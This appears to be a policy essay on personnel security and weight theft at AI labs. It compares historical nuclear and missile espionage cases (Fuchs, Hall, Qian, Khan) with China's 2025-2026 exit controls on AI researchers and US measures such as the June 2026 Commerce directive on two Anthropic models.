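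The vetting failed even though MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had the information it needed. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC report on newly opened files, found that MI5 never properly investigated Fuchs despite information from Germany that he had been a Communist Party member. This was partly excusable, because the information came from the Nazi authorities, who called many of their opponents Communists. The ministries were also in a hurry. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on the researcher's blog Coldspur, describes how Fuchs's career advanced for months while the formal checks were still under way.

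In 1949 Fuchs told Harwell's security officer that his father was moving to Leipzig, in the Soviet zone of Germany, where the Russians might use him to put pressure on Fuchs. Security officers at AI labs worry about this kind of coercion, but Fuchs had already been helping the Russians for years without being threatened.

American codebreakers in the secret Venona programme identified Klaus Fuchs from Soviet messages. He confessed after a series of interviews, and on 1 March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. According to The National Archives' catalogue, the conviction rested solely on his confession because the investigation had produced no evidence of its own. The government then took away his British nationality.

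Theodore Hall was a native-born American, so a nationality check would not have flagged him. The Manhattan Project hired him from Harvard at 18 and assigned him to experiments for the plutonium bomb. In October 1944, while on leave in New York for his 19th birthday, he looked for a Soviet agent. According to The Nation, a friend helped him find one, who was sceptical until Hall produced convincing material. Hall passed on details of the bomb and several processes for purifying plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Theodore Hall*.

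The codebreakers identified Hall in 1949. The FBI questioned him in 1951 and let him go, because he did not confess and a trial would have revealed Venona to the Soviets. He moved to England and did biological research at Cambridge. According to the Nuclear Museum, he explained in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous. Goldschmidt gave much the same reason for briefing de Gaulle.

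The damage was far greater than at Montreal. The Nuclear Museum judges that the Soviet Union got the bomb sooner and more cheaply than it would have alone. Fuchs and Hall worked independently, so Soviet physicists could check one man's information against the other's. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

American law treated the British as a risk at about the time Fuchs left America. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Churchill and Roosevelt had decided to pool "all available British and American brains and resources". The agreement also let the American president set the terms for post-war commercial benefits. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, quotes that clause. In September 1944 the two leaders initialled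 a one-page note promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it.

Someone misfiled Roosevelt's copy of the promise, and after his death, Delime recounts, American officials learned of it from the British and had to ask them for the text. Congress's atomic energy committee did not hear of the Quebec Agreement until May 1947, so most members of Congress did not know what the president had agreed to when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The Act created a category of "restricted data" and barred the government from sharing it with any other country, including allies.

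British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before, according to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*. They had good reason to be angry, because two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235 rather than tons. *Crucial?*, a scholarly article on the British contribution, explains that this finding made a bomb look possible. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb without American help. Britain tested it in October 1952, and Congress did not allow close cooperation on weapons again until 1958.

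The Act came too late as a security measure, because Fuchs had already passed on what he knew. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years before Britain did. If the United States had refused to let British staff into Los Alamos in 1943, it would have kept Fuchs out, but it would also have lost the rest of the British team and would not have kept out Hall.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States cut off Qian Xuesen's access to his work because it suspected him of being a Communist, then refused to let him leave the country. He had worked on rockets at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and received commendations from the American military during the Second World War. According to Seton Hall University, he applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year the FBI accused him of having belonged to the American Communist Party, citing his friendships with pro-Communist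 students at Caltech in the 1930s. He denied it, but the government revoked his security clearance.

Qian took this as an insult and prepared to return to China. According to Qi's *Qian Xuesen*, an article for a Chinese American history project, the authorities detained him for more than ten days at Terminal Island, near Los Angeles, and then kept him under both a deportation order and house arrest for five years. In 1955 the United States released him in exchange for American pilots whom China had captured during the Korean War. President Eisenhower's stated reason was that later research had overtaken whatever secrets Qian had known in 1950, according to the essay *America's Greatest Strategic Blunder*.

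Eisenhower was probably right about the secrets. In a 1998 briefing, the Defense Intelligence Agency accused Qian of taking Titan missile technology to China, but FAS's *Tsien Hsue-Shen and the Secret* points out that the Air Force awarded the first Titan development contract only in October 1955, after he had left. China gained an engineer who could train others and run a large programme, abilities that do not go out of date in five years. Qian went on to lead the development of the Dongfeng missiles.

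Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary, said that forcing Qian out of the United States was "the stupidest thing this country ever did", according to the Nuclear Museum. That overstates Qian's contribution to China's missile programme, which also had Soviet help and whose first Dongfeng missile was a copy of a Soviet rocket. Qian had applied for American citizenship in the year the Communists took power in Beijing, which is good evidence that he meant to stay in California, though nobody can be sure that he would have.

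### The Germans taken to the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union first tried to persuade German rocket specialists to work for it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, the Soviet rocket engineer Boris Chertok recalled sending people into the American zone of Germany in 1945 to win over the leading specialists, with little success. The historian Mick notes in *Serving Two Dictators*, a chapter on the Germans in Soviet service, that the Allies did not intend to punish the specialists they hired, even for using slave labour.

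When persuasion failed, Ivan Serov, a deputy of the Soviet security chief Lavrentiy Beria, told the heads of the design offices in the Soviet zone to list their most useful people and to keep quiet so that nobody would flee west. On 22 October 1946, he used 2,500 counterintelligence officers to send the chosen specialists to the Soviet Union, whether or not they wanted to go, according to Aviation of World War II, a history website. Of the 2,200 people on his list, 1,250 worked on aircraft, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. The rest worked in nuclear technology, rocketry, electronics, radar and chemistry.

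It is harder to establish how much work the Soviet Union got out of the several hundred Germans at its rocket facilities. The major Soviet memoirs barely mention them, and the most cited one maintains that Soviet engineers had mastered the basics by 1947, according to War on the Rocks. Soviet veterans had reason to play down foreign help. Ministry documents became available only late and in small numbers, as Harrison (2000) notes in a chapter on Soviet rocketry.

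German rocket engineers helped the Soviet Union launch captured V-2 missiles in 1947, and the next year it flew its own copy. After that, Soviet managers kept the Germans on an island in a lake and away from the most secret work. The Germans' own missile designs never went into production, and most of the group went home in the early 1950s. The aircraft specialists achieved more. A team under the Austrian engineer Ferdinand Brandner developed the turboprop engine that powers the Tu-95 bomber, which Russia still flies.

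Forced labour worked best on things the Soviets could check for themselves, such as a rocket that already existed or an engine on a test stand. It worked badly for advanced missile design, where the Germans needed secrets that Soviet managers would not trust them with. The United States meanwhile hired the V-2's chief designer, Wernher von Braun, and much of his team on contracts. It got more from them than the Soviets got from their Germans, but it also started with better people, since many of the leading Germans had chosen to surrender to the Americans.

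### A. Q. Khan

Scientists compelled to work for one state could later take what they learned to another. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviets had recruited from a prisoner-of-war camp, helped them develop a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. He went home in 1956 and rebuilt it in the West largely from memory. In the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to make centrifuge technology secret, partly because it feared that a foreigner might get hold of the designs.

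In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, joined a Dutch company called FDO. It was a subcontractor of Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Urenco's rules required a joint committee of the three countries to approve any outside national who worked on the project, but nobody asked the committee about Khan.

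*Part 1* (2021) of a series on the affair, which summarises a British government file, gives the best account of how Khan gained access. Through a misunderstanding, FDO gave him secret documents although his clearance for the project covered only the lowest grade. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He took papers home, where his wife helped with the translation, and colleagues saw him in the production area with a writing pad. It later emerged that he had asked staff to photograph drawings for him and that some had been offered trips to Pakistan.

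Nothing in the file suggests that Khan joined FDO to steal. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. According to TNI's *Project Butter Factory*, Khan had grown up in India and hated it, and he probably decided to steal then. *Part 1* cautions that this is a reading of one British file. If it is right, a perfect background check in 1972 would have passed him, and only a later review could have caught the change.

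Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reported that FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work in 1975 after plant officials caught him reading secret documents he had no reason to see. Later that year he went on holiday to Pakistan and did not come back. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister at the time, said long afterwards that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. The Dutch didn't tell their British and German partners about Khan for four years, and an angry member of the British Parliament raised this in a debate (Hansard, 1979).

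German television broke the story in 1979. The Dutch government's published report could not establish conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secrets, though Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch site on the history of nuclear energy, describes it as heavily censored. One witness said that officials had told him to burn letters and keep his mouth shut, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. An appeal court threw out the verdict over procedural errors, and the case files later went missing from the court's archive, Dawn reported.

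According to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, Khan had access to at least three centrifuge designs and probably a fourth, which resembles a Pakistani machine that black marketeers sold to Iran and Libya. He also had a complete list of Urenco's suppliers. The list may have been just as useful as the designs, because Pakistan still had to build the machines. In 1976 it bought 6,200 special steel tubes from a Dutch firm, according to an American diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive's *The Khan Affair*. Khan also kept writing to former colleagues for help.

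### How well nationality predicted betrayal

| Scientist | Nationality at the time | State that received information |
|---|---|---|
| Auger, Guéron and Goldschmidt | French | France |
| Halban | French, formerly Austrian | France |
| Khan | Pakistani | Pakistan |
| Fuchs | British, formerly German | Soviet Union |
| Hall | American | Soviet Union |
| Qian | Chinese | None known before he left America |

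On this evidence, nationality is a fair guide to which state a foreign scientist will help, if he helps any, but not to who will help an enemy. The table can't give a rate, because all but one of these men are well known because of what they disclosed.

Cherwell's list of October 1944 is a better test, because he drew it up without knowing what would happen. It named seven people he wanted to stop from travelling, none of them British. Three of the seven had already briefed de Gaulle, and Halban talked to Joliot the following month. Another, the Italian physicist Bruno Pontecorvo, defected to the Soviet Union in 1950, although nobody has proved that he passed on secrets. The list did well, given that it was based largely on nationality. But the Montreal Laboratory also had a Soviet spy who wasn't on it, the British physicist Alan Nunn May. He ended up as acting head of the laboratory's physics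 division, and gave Moscow reports and samples of uranium.

Political conviction predicted spying for Moscow better than nationality did. Fuchs and Nunn May had both been Communists, and a rule against Communist associations would have stopped them. But much the same rule drove out Qian, on thinner evidence. It would also have removed many American physicists who had left-wing friends in the 1930s.

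None of the men who passed on secrets in these six cases seems to have done so under threat. Guéron and his colleagues asked for their meeting with de Gaulle, Fuchs and Hall sought out the Soviets, and by most accounts Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. States used force openly, on people they already controlled, as the Soviet Union did with the Germans and the United States with Qian. These cases include no example of a state coercing an insider at a distance through family at home, but such coercion would leave few traces, so its absence is only weak evidence that it was rare.

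### What exclusion and compulsion achieved

Excluding people worked, or would have worked, when it happened before they learned anything. If FDO had followed Urenco's own rules, Khan might never have seen the German papers, and the Netherlands would have lost one translator. Officials had assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, but *Part 1* points out that the clearance system was never meant to stop the spread of nuclear technology. A rule restricting access to one set of documents would have done more good than a general judgement of Khan's character.

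A broad rule would have done far more harm. If Britain had barred foreigners and the foreign-born from atomic research in 1940, it would have kept out Fuchs but also lost Frisch, Peierls, Halban and Kowarski, and much of the project with them.

Excluding scientists who already knew the secrets did little except remove their reasons to cooperate. The British and Qian kept what they knew and took it elsewhere. Groves planned to lock up the French scientists six months after they had told de Gaulle the main secret, which would have deprived the Montreal Laboratory of two people its director considered indispensable. Cockcroft did better by offering real responsibility, a fixed term and a promise of visits home. His offer did not prevent disclosure, since the briefing in Ottawa took place while he was still settling the terms, but people who were free to leave when their contracts ended produced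 a reactor and a plutonium process for him.

### What the record leaves out

These cases are famous because they were dramatic. Thousands of other foreign and foreign-born scientists worked on secret projects in the same decades, kept their oaths and gave historians no reason to write about them. Without some count of them, nobody can say how risky it was to employ a Frenchman in 1944 or a Pakistani in 1972. The record also leaves out spies who were never caught. Hall was not publicly named until the United States released the Venona messages in the 1990s, and Venona covered only Soviet intelligence.

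The biggest difference from AI is how much a thief still needs after the theft. A bomb or centrifuge design is only useful to a state with the factories, materials and engineers to build it. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb in 1945 and needed four more years to build one. Pakistan had Khan's designs by the end of 1975 but did not produce weapons-grade uranium until the 1980s. Its purchases of tubes and electrical equipment also gave other governments a chance to notice. Someone who copied a model's weights would need only suitable computers to run it. If a government kept quiet about such a theft for four years, as the Dutch did about Khan, its allies would not find out until the model was no longer worth having.

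## China's travel and employment controls on AI staff

China now applies exit control to people who build AI, as the United States did to Qian Xuesen in the 1950s. Restrictions on individual researchers' travel were first reported in 2025, and nearly everything known about them comes from unnamed sources. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published two regulations that also affect technical staff. Press coverage often doesn't distinguish the unpublished restrictions from the regulations, which makes the restrictions look better documented than they are.

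### Passports at DeepSeek

The Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model. On 1 March *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travel to the United States. The authorities strongly advised them to avoid unnecessary trips but did not ban travel. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reports that officials feared experts would leak sensitive information, American companies would acquire valuable technology, or a foreign government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

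Later that month The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees so that they could not leave the country without approval. Most of them worked in research and development, as NDTV recounts. The stated worry was a leak of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". The Information had three anonymous sources, according to The Verge Today's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*.

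The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* covered the surrender of passports in March 2025, so some later accounts are wrong to date it to December 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, is also wrong to put it "earlier this year".

It is less clear who gave the order. The Asia Business Daily attributes the confiscation to the Chinese government in one sentence and to High-Flyer in another. The Decoder reported that it was unconfirmed whether the company or the authorities were responsible. The number of people affected was also unknown, but it was probably small because DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time.

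### Approval before travel

The controls reached other private companies in 2026. Some AI engineers previously had to report their travel plans but could still go, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring certain people at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, to get approval before going abroad.

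Officials choose whom to restrict by how much their work matters to the country, rather than by seniority alone, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. This makes sense if the aim is to keep know-how in China, since a junior engineer may know more about training a model than a vice-president does. But it means researchers can't tell from their job titles whether the restrictions cover them. No agency has published criteria, and Bloomberg's sources didn't say how many people were covered.

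Reuters' *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* says the agency could not immediately verify the Bloomberg report. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer Information Age's questions. Most of the other coverage repeats Bloomberg, so it adds little confirmation. The Next Web also attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that researchers at several firms had to hand their passports to their employers. The summaries by Reuters and Information Age mention only travel approval, so the evidence for passport surrender outside DeepSeek is weak.

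Bloomberg reported on 28 September that spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now also need Beijing's permission to go abroad, even for a short trip, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expected officials to lengthen the list. If the report is right, this seriously tightens the controls, because an executive who travels alone on an approved trip has a strong reason to come back if the family must stay in China.

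### The outbound investment rules

Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council's Regulations on Outbound Investment, Order No. 837, on 5 May 2026. The government published them on 1 June and they took effect on 1 July. They mainly govern Chinese investment abroad, but one clause concerns staff. Where an export is prohibited, the clause also restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The same restriction covers organising work abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad.

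Without the clause, a company barred from exporting a technology could still send abroad the engineers who know how to build it. The clause seems to target whoever sends or organises the staff, so it applies less clearly to an engineer who resigns and takes a job in California.

Officials gave a broader reason for the regulations in an interview, Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026). China had long managed outbound investment through ministries' own rules and policy documents, which the officials considered inadequate as geopolitical risk rose. They wanted a higher-ranking law that would protect investors as well as national security.

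### The exit rules

The other regulation is the Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration (国务院关于出境入境管理的规定), Order No. 841. The State Council promulgated it on 22 July 2026, according to Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026). The government announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September, as Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) said it would, so reports from August describe rules that were not yet in force.

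Only a small part of the regulation's 19 articles concerns technology. Article 4 lets the authorities stop a Chinese citizen from leaving in three situations, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

- The person has served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities can impose a ban of six months to three years.
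- The person has done something unlawful abroad that endangers national security and interests. A central government department can impose a ban of the same length, starting when the person returns to China. So can the government of their home province, after Chinese diplomats or another body have verified the facts.
- The person has broken export-control, technology-transfer or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The Ministry of Commerce or another central department can impose a ban, and the article sets no time limit.

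Lawyers disagree about how broadly the technology ground applies. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, hold that it requires an actual violation, and that a person's occupation or employer is not enough. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by the Japanese export-control body CISTEC, says Article 4 gives a clear legal basis for bans on anyone who may threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. The wording favours Song and Guan's reading, but this offers researchers limited reassurance, because the department that imposes a ban also decides whether there was a violation.

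An AI researcher could break the rules without stealing anything. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage, a portable device or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to conduct a review before an employee leaves to join a competitor abroad. The American deemed-export rule also covers conversations, but it restricts sharing knowledge with a foreign colleague, while Article 4 lets Chinese officials stop someone who has the knowledge from leaving the country.

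Article 4 covers only Chinese citizens, so it does not apply to people who have become citizens of another country. But CISTEC points to Article 28 of the older exit law, which lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, and could apply to an alleged export-control offence.

### Who decides, and whether anyone can appeal

The regulation elaborates on a power that officials already had. Article 12(5) of the National People's Congress's *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), in force since July 2013, lets them stop citizens from leaving the country if they "may endanger national security or interests". The Passport Law lets officials refuse a passport on similar grounds. Neither power depends on a past violation, so officials could still stop a researcher under the 2012 law even if Song and Guan's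 narrow reading of Article 4 is correct.

A formal exit ban takes effect at the border once the deciding authority has notified the immigration service. Song and Guan, writing mainly about public officials, explain that an employer's approval procedures and custody of passports have a different legal basis. It is unclear whether any such basis covers a private hedge fund.

| Control | Who decides | Reason given | Way to challenge it | Evidence |
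|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport held by High-Flyer | High-Flyer, possibly on official instructions | Possible leak of trade or state secrets | None reported | Unnamed sources |
| Approval before travel | Government agencies that the reports do not name | The person's strategic importance | None reported | Unnamed sources |
| Exit ban on technology grounds | Ministry of Commerce or another central department | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | Written notice of avenues of redress, with exceptions | Published regulation |

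Under Article 6, the authority that imposes a formal ban must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress, unless giving notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Officials could easily invoke the national security exception for an AI researcher whose knowledge they consider a security matter, and the researcher might then learn of the ban only at the airport.

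People under the unpublished controls may be even worse off, because a researcher whose employer holds their passport may have no official decision to contest. The Next Web calls passport surrender an informal exit ban without judicial review, which seems fair.

Human Rights Watch objected to China's exit restrictions in February 2025, before the reports about AI staff. Its objection concerned Tibetans and Uyghurs, applicants from areas that the police associate with fraud or illegal emigration, and public employees who had to hand in their passports. Its legal argument applies to AI researchers too. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed, recognises everyone's freedom to leave any country. A government may limit that freedom for national security, but the limit must be necessary, proportionate and the least restrictive measure that works. The government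 must also explain specifically how a person's departure would threaten security. Human Rights Watch concluded that China's broad laws do not meet these requirements.

The travel-approval list looks even harder to defend on that standard, since no published rule explains who is on it, while Article 4 at least names a type of violation and a deciding authority. Reuters' *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026) quotes Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's China policy agency, as saying the regulation would "legalise" border controls that previously had no legal basis. He was especially worried about Taiwanese who work in technology. Beijing replied that the rules give Taiwanese better legal protection.

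### Beijing's reasons

Most of the exit regulation covers ordinary border matters, such as travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that arrange documents. It also aims to protect Chinese citizens from criminals who lure them abroad and force them to work in online scams. The Cyberspace Administration of China said the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). This reasonably describes the published text, but not the approval list, which reportedly applies to people not accused of breaking any rule.

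The fears that officials reportedly expressed in 2025 had some basis. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States in December 2018, and she could not go home until September 2021. American companies also compete hard for AI researchers. Tom's Hardware mentions bonuses of $100 million from Meta, and the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that such offers made China's restrictions unsurprising. The United States also restricts what its citizens may do for Chinese chipmakers, though it does not require private AI researchers to ask permission before traveling.

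### What the controls protect

The travel controls do little to protect model weights. DeepSeek releases models openly, so a foreign rival can download them. Even at a lab that keeps its weights secret, a travel ban would not stop an employee from sending a file. But the controls can keep know-how in China, and in particular the people who could use it to build the next model for somebody else.

That is an advantage because a company that hires an experienced researcher gets years of judgement that no single document contains. As with Qian, the secrets a researcher knows go out of date sooner than the ability to lead a project. A short ban might therefore be enough to protect secrets, while a ban with no time limit makes more sense for keeping the researcher.

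It is hard to tell how many people would have left without the controls. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who trained in the United States had returned to China. This suggests that DeepSeek could assemble its staff without anyone's passport being confiscated. But a sample of people who worked for DeepSeek is bound to include many who stayed or returned, and it can't show what they would do if Meta offered them very high pay.

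The controls may also lead China to lose some of the talent they are meant to keep. Tom's Hardware argues that ambitious engineers might leave early, before officials consider them important enough to restrict, and that Chinese researchers abroad might decide not to return. Walsh said that returns to China might now be "one way journeys". Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as Nusca (2026) reports in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. These are predictions, and the available data can't yet confirm or refute them. The Economist found that more foreign-trained Chinese researchers were going home, but its finding covers the years up to 2025, mostly before the controls.

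For labs outside China, the immediate problem is that Chinese employees who visit home may not be allowed to leave again. Article 4 expressly allows bans that start on a person's return. Working for a foreign lab is not in itself a violation, at least on Song and Guan's reading, but officials could still allege that the employee took controlled technology from an earlier job in China, or could use the broader power in the 2012 law. Intelligence officers can also question an employee about a lab's security much more easily if the employee can't leave China than if they are in London.

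None of the reported cases involves an employee of an American frontier lab on a family visit. In the closest case, the authorities kept the founders of Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots, in China while reviewing the company's sale to Meta. But staff can be afraid to visit home without knowing of a case like their own. Some will stay away, and although the authorities can't physically reach them abroad, they can still reach their parents in China.

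## United States measures on AI lab staff in 2025 and 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using two Anthropic models. The US government has also offered labs help with vetting and given technology executives military rank. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, has considered requiring some AI researchers to get security clearances. Of these measures, only the vetting offer is clearly meant to protect model weights.

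| Measure | Binding? | Whom it reaches | What it protects or provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, June 2026 | Yes, until its withdrawal | All foreign users of two models, including Anthropic's staff | Mainly the models' hacking abilities |
| Vetting help under a presidential memorandum, June 2026 | On agencies, not on labs | Staff of labs that accept | Weights and other lab secrets |
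| Reserve of AI experts under the same memorandum | On agencies, not on experts | Experts outside government | Expertise for the government |
| Detachment 201, June 2025 | On its officers | Four technology executives | Advice for the Army |
| NSA proposals, late 2026 | Unclear | Cryptography researchers at AI companies | Encryption |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Six companies | The public, from dangerous model behaviour |

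### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is a version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as suspending access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", expressly including Anthropic's foreign employees.

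In the letter, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any export of the models, including a deemed export to a foreigner inside the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". He said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which carries the Reuters report. He relied on a power over emerging technologies in the 2018 export control law. One export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

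Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to NDTV, researchers at Amazon had found that Fable 5 could be prompted to reveal flaws in vulnerable code. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

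Accounts of what happened before the letter are hard to reconcile. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. According to The State of AI's summary of the press coverage, *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), Axios reported that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the release back and that Anthropic had refused. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and that Amodei would do neither.

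The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Some observers therefore saw the directive as punishment. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was punishment or extreme hawkishness. Officials acted against only one company, which is consistent with either a grudge or concern about one particular jailbreak.

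None of these explanations involves an employee, and nobody in the public accounts accused Anthropic's foreign staff of stealing or leaking anything. They lost access because Lutnick had required a licence for every foreigner, which under the deemed-export rule included the company's own engineers.

### Why everyone lost access

Just Security explains that Anthropic shut the two models off for all customers, including Americans, because it couldn't screen its users by nationality. It could have screened its staff much more easily, since American employers must check every new hire's right to work. A directive limited to employees would therefore have been workable, unlike one covering hundreds of millions of users. The disruption from a global shutdown also gave the government a strong reason to settle quickly, and a future order aimed only at staff would not cause that disruption.

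It is unclear which employees the order covered. Just Security describes the letter in the terms of export law, which doesn't count green card holders as foreign persons, so they would normally keep their access. Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", and Kahn of "non-citizen employees", which would also include green card holders. At a lab that employs many immigrants, the choice of term could decide whether whole teams can work.

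The government's legal authority was also in doubt. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally don't export AI models, because customers use them remotely and the regulations don't control remote access. That objection is strong for foreign customers who use a model through a website, but weaker for foreign employees who can open the model's files, because the regulations plainly cover releasing controlled technology to them. No court tested either point before the government withdrew the order.

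Officials relaxed the controls in stages. In late June they let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to DW. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly covered deemed exports, so foreign employees could use the models again without a licence. In exchange Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

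The directive did little for the security of the weights. It reduced the number of people with authorised access for 18 days, but it excluded people by nationality, regardless of whether they could copy the files. A foreign researcher who only typed questions into Mythos lost access, while an American engineer who administered the servers was unaffected. Lutnick's stated concern was that a foreign military would use the models, which it could do through an ordinary account if the safeguards failed.

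Opponents focused on what defenders would lose. More than 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that Mythos was good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that taking the best tools away from defenders without a good reason was dangerous.

### The idea of barring foreign staff everywhere

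The directive alarmed other labs partly because officials had already discussed a broader restriction. The Information reported that they had floated barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models. Just Security relays that industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order Trump signed in early June. That order set up a voluntary scheme in which the government checks the most advanced models for up to a month before release.

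The published accounts of the proposal don't make clear whether officials meant all foreigners or only citizens of certain countries, or whether they wanted to restrict ordinary use of a model or only access to its weights. A lab could probably keep some foreign staff away from the files that hold the weights without stopping their research, but many of them couldn't do their jobs if they had to be kept away from the model altogether.

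The State of AI reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff on the weekend after the directive that the company had pressed officials hard about the threat, because it believed a lab could keep its lead only by recruiting from every country. Companies can apply for licences, so Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* goes too far when it suggests that a general rule of this kind might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, given how many foreigners work on them. But BIS licenses one person at a time, and a lab with hundreds of foreign engineers could fall months behind while it waited.

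The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the directive would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go back to China. The directive lasted less than three weeks, which was probably too short to test his prediction. It may affect people choosing where to start a career more, because the government showed that it could shut them out of their work overnight. Just Security notes that the settlement covered only those two models, so the department could do the same to another lab.

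### Help with vetting

A week before the directive, Trump signed a much friendlier measure, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. These may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises and better protection for data centres. The memorandum also mentions distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

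These clauses address the theft of weights much more directly than the June directive does. An intelligence agency may know that a job applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign service, or that the same service has approached other people at the company. A lab has no lawful way to find this out itself. Agencies can also update their information later, which would have mattered in the case of A. Q. Khan, who probably decided to steal only after he had started work.

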